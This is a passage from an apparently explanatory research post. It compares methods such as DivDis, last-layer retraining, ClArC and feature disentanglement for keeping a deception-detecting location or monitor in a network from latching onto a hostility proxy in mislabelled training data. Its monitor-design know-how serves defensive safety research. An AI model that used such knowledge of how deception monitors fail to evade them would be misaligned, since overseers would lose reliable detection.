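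If A withdrew the labels from all 20 true messages that sound angry, the angle would fall to 43°. But A may be sure about angry messages and unsure about friendly ones. The two lies that sound friendly would then lose their labels, and the angle would stay at about 50°. The company should therefore not rely on A's confidence alone. If it knows the proxy, someone with access to the facts could check every labelled message that sounds angry. Even if it doesn't, that person could check a random sample.

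### Learning several hypotheses before choosing one

Developers can train several interpretations of the labels and choose between them later, instead of relying on training to produce the intended one. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give one network several output layers, or *heads*. They train every head to fit the labelled data and add a loss that pushes the heads' predictions on separate, unlabelled data towards statistical independence. The loss rewards independence rather than disagreement because one head could disagree with another by reversing its answers while using the same feature.

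The developers then label a few examples on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that classifies the most of them correctly. If one head detected deception and another detected hostility, those examples would be friendly lies and hostile but truthful messages. The company could find them this way without knowing what the proxy is or searching 20,000 random messages for 40 friendly lies.

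Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs in which every labelled waterbird appeared on water and every labelled land bird on land. The unlabelled photographs included other combinations. With two heads, the method reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two heads or models. In their tests with complete correlations, the method did better with four extra labels than either of two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

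DivDis, Lee and colleagues' method, is less reliable on other data. On a standard set of celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while a method that gives more weight to examples an earlier model got wrong reached 81.1%. But the second method needed labels for the proxy to choose its settings. When Lee and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, it fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

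The method also needs unlabelled data in which the concept and the proxy differ. Of the company's 100,000 messages, 4,000 are hostile but truthful, and only 200 are friendly but deceptive. Deception and hostility are also correlated in these messages, so if one head tracked deception exactly and another tracked hostility exactly, their predictions would not be independent. Because the extra loss favours independent predictions, it could push the heads towards something else.

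The last few labels, which choose between two opposing heads, must come from someone other than A. If A labels by tone, more labels from A make the wrong choice more certain. More labels help when their errors are independent. If each has a 20% chance of being wrong, a single label chooses the wrong head 20% of the time, while a majority of five does so about 6% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested output heads, so giving each hypothesis its own reserved location would be a new experiment.

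### Retraining on selected examples

*Last Layer Re-training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko et al., 2022) proposed a repair that takes less compute. Developers retrain only the network's final linear layer, using a small set with equal numbers of each combination of concept and proxy. With 100 messages, the company would use 25 hostile lies, 25 friendly lies, 25 angry truths and 25 friendly truths, so that tone would give no information about truthfulness.

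This method requires knowing the proxy, and it works only if the network already represents deception well enough for a linear layer to find it. It was one of the two methods that needed more labels than DivDis in the bird experiment, but it used labels more efficiently than ordinary training did.

Balanced retraining also changes how the model uses its representations, but not where they are. If the company reserved a single direction, retraining a monitor on the score along it could adjust the alarm threshold but could not separate deception from hostility. If the company reserved several dimensions, retraining could find a better direction within them. In either case, retraining would not move missing parts of deception into the reserved location or remove hostility from it before ablation.

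Errors in the rare combinations matter more after balancing, because 25 friendly lies carry as much weight as 25 messages of a common kind. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test in which up to 60% of the labels in rare combinations are wrong and the other labels are unchanged. It also notes that the standard bird dataset contains mislabelled examples.

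Delzer and Bender found that the choice of settings became unreliable when the data used to make it contained few examples of the rare combinations. They also tried to identify these combinations automatically by grouping maps of which parts of each image influenced the classifier. This worked poorly when features were complicated or the imbalance was severe, so a developer may still have to label the proxy by hand.

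Liu and colleagues avoid those labels by retraining on the examples about which a model is most confident. Once the student has learned from the teacher's labels, they keep its most confident examples and retrain it with the loss

(1 − pᵍ)/g

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label and g is a setting between 0 and 1. The usual loss, −ln p, grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a confidently rejected label can have a very large effect. This loss can never exceed 1/g.

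The retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative gains of 4.3% to 11.7% across four image datasets. But in every comparison, either the teacher's or the student's data were balanced. When the teacher was biased and the student's data were balanced, the confident subset tended to omit more minority examples. Liu and colleagues see this as useful because it brings the student's data closer to the teacher's. For the company it is a reason for caution, because friendly lies are the minority it needs to keep. A's labels and the company's messages are both unbalanced, and the retraining was not designed for that combination. Dong and colleagues' experiment with seed words also showed that confidence can be a poor guide when the labels follow a recognizable feature.

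### Making the location ignore a known proxy

If the company knows that the proxy is hostility, it can measure a direction for hostility and train the location to ignore it. The *Class Artifact Compensation* methods, or ClArC, do this for image classifiers. A-ClArC adds the unwanted direction to activations during further training, so that the classifier learns not to depend on it. P-ClArC needs no further training. It sets each activation's extent along that direction to the average for examples without the proxy. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced RR-ClArC, which penalizes the classifier's sensitivity directly:

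penalty = (gradient of the output with respect to the activation · h)²

Here h is the unwanted direction. The penalty is zero when a small movement along h leaves the output unchanged.

The score at the reserved location could make good use of A's labels by using only the part of A's signal at right angles to h, the hostility direction. Tone is easier to label than truthfulness, so the company could measure h by subtracting the average activation of non-hostile messages from that of hostile ones. About 16.7% of hostile messages are lies, compared with 0.2% of the others, so h would lean about 9° towards deception. The resulting signal would be only 9° from deception, which in the simplified model is better than replacing 40 labels with friendly lies.

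The result depends on hostility being the only proxy, because an unlisted one, such as the layout of scam emails, would remain. It also depends on measuring h well. Dreyer and colleagues added known artefacts to images and recorded how the activations changed. Directions based on differences between averages had an overall cosine above 0.9 with that change, compared with less than 0.6 for directions from trained classifiers. But Corbetta and colleagues got their most reliable results on eye scans from classifier directions, so the best choice may depend on how the direction is used.

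RR-ClArC keeps the direction h fixed by freezing the layers up to the one where developers measure it. When a location is formed during pretraining, all of the language model's layers are still learning, so the direction for hostility would move and the company would have to keep measuring it. In Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison, methods based on explanations of a model's behaviour, including P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, generally did better than balanced retraining and a method that minimizes the worst group's loss. Both ClArC methods still required labels for the proxy.

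### Giving the proxy its own location

The company could also reserve a second location for hostility. Under anchoring, it could pull hostile messages towards a direction u at right angles to v. A hostile lie would then be pulled towards both u and v, but its activation has length one, so it could not align fully with both. Halfway between them, its cosine with each would be 0.71. Friendly lies would be pulled only towards v, and angry truths identified as honest only towards u.

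Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested a similar arrangement in image classifiers. They divided the latent activation into one part for the intended label and another for a known proxy. In chest X-rays, for example, the label was fluid around the lungs and the proxy was the patient's sex. Each part had its own classifier, and some versions added a penalty for statistical dependence between the two parts. When the label and proxy were strongly correlated, the shortcut-reduction methods they tested improved classification. The best results came from combining separation with *rebalancing*, which repeats examples of rare label-proxy combinations during training.

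The combination makes sense because deception and hostility are correlated in the company's data. Correct scores for the two would also be correlated, so a penalty for dependence between the scores would discourage even a correct separation. Repeating friendly lies and angry truths weakens that correlation before the penalty is applied. But the repeated examples won't have much variety if A has found only two friendly lies.

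This is the closest available test of giving a proxy its own location, but it used labels for both properties and did not use anchoring or gradient routing. Fraser and Wielopolski anchored red and vividness in the same network, but red's axis lay inside the two-dimensional subspace for vividness, so the experiment did not try to separate the two concepts. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* leaves anchoring several concepts of varying similarity to future work.

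### Reserving more space than the concept needs

The same post proposes reserving a larger subspace, an idea it calls speculative. This could improve coverage, because deception might need one dimension for false claims and another for misleading omissions. It would also give the company a smaller region to search for the right direction after training.

Making the subspace larger than the concept needs does not exclude a proxy, because a hostile lie incurs no penalty if the subspace contains both deception and hostility. None of the anchoring experiments has tested an oversized subspace against a correlated proxy. Fraser and Wielopolski's subspace for hue had only the two dimensions that a colour wheel needs.

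In the simplified model, reserving the whole plane that contains deception and hostility would let the company remove deception completely, whereas suppressing a single tilted direction would leave some behind. But the plane is not exclusive to deception, so the network would also lose hostility and might no longer recognize an angry customer. For monitoring, the company could keep the larger subspace and use a small balanced set to find the best direction inside it. If it ablated the subspace, it would need to test what else the network lost, including abilities that happened to occupy the spare dimensions. Repulsion could keep unrelated content out of that space, but the pull on A's labelled messages would still draw hostility in.
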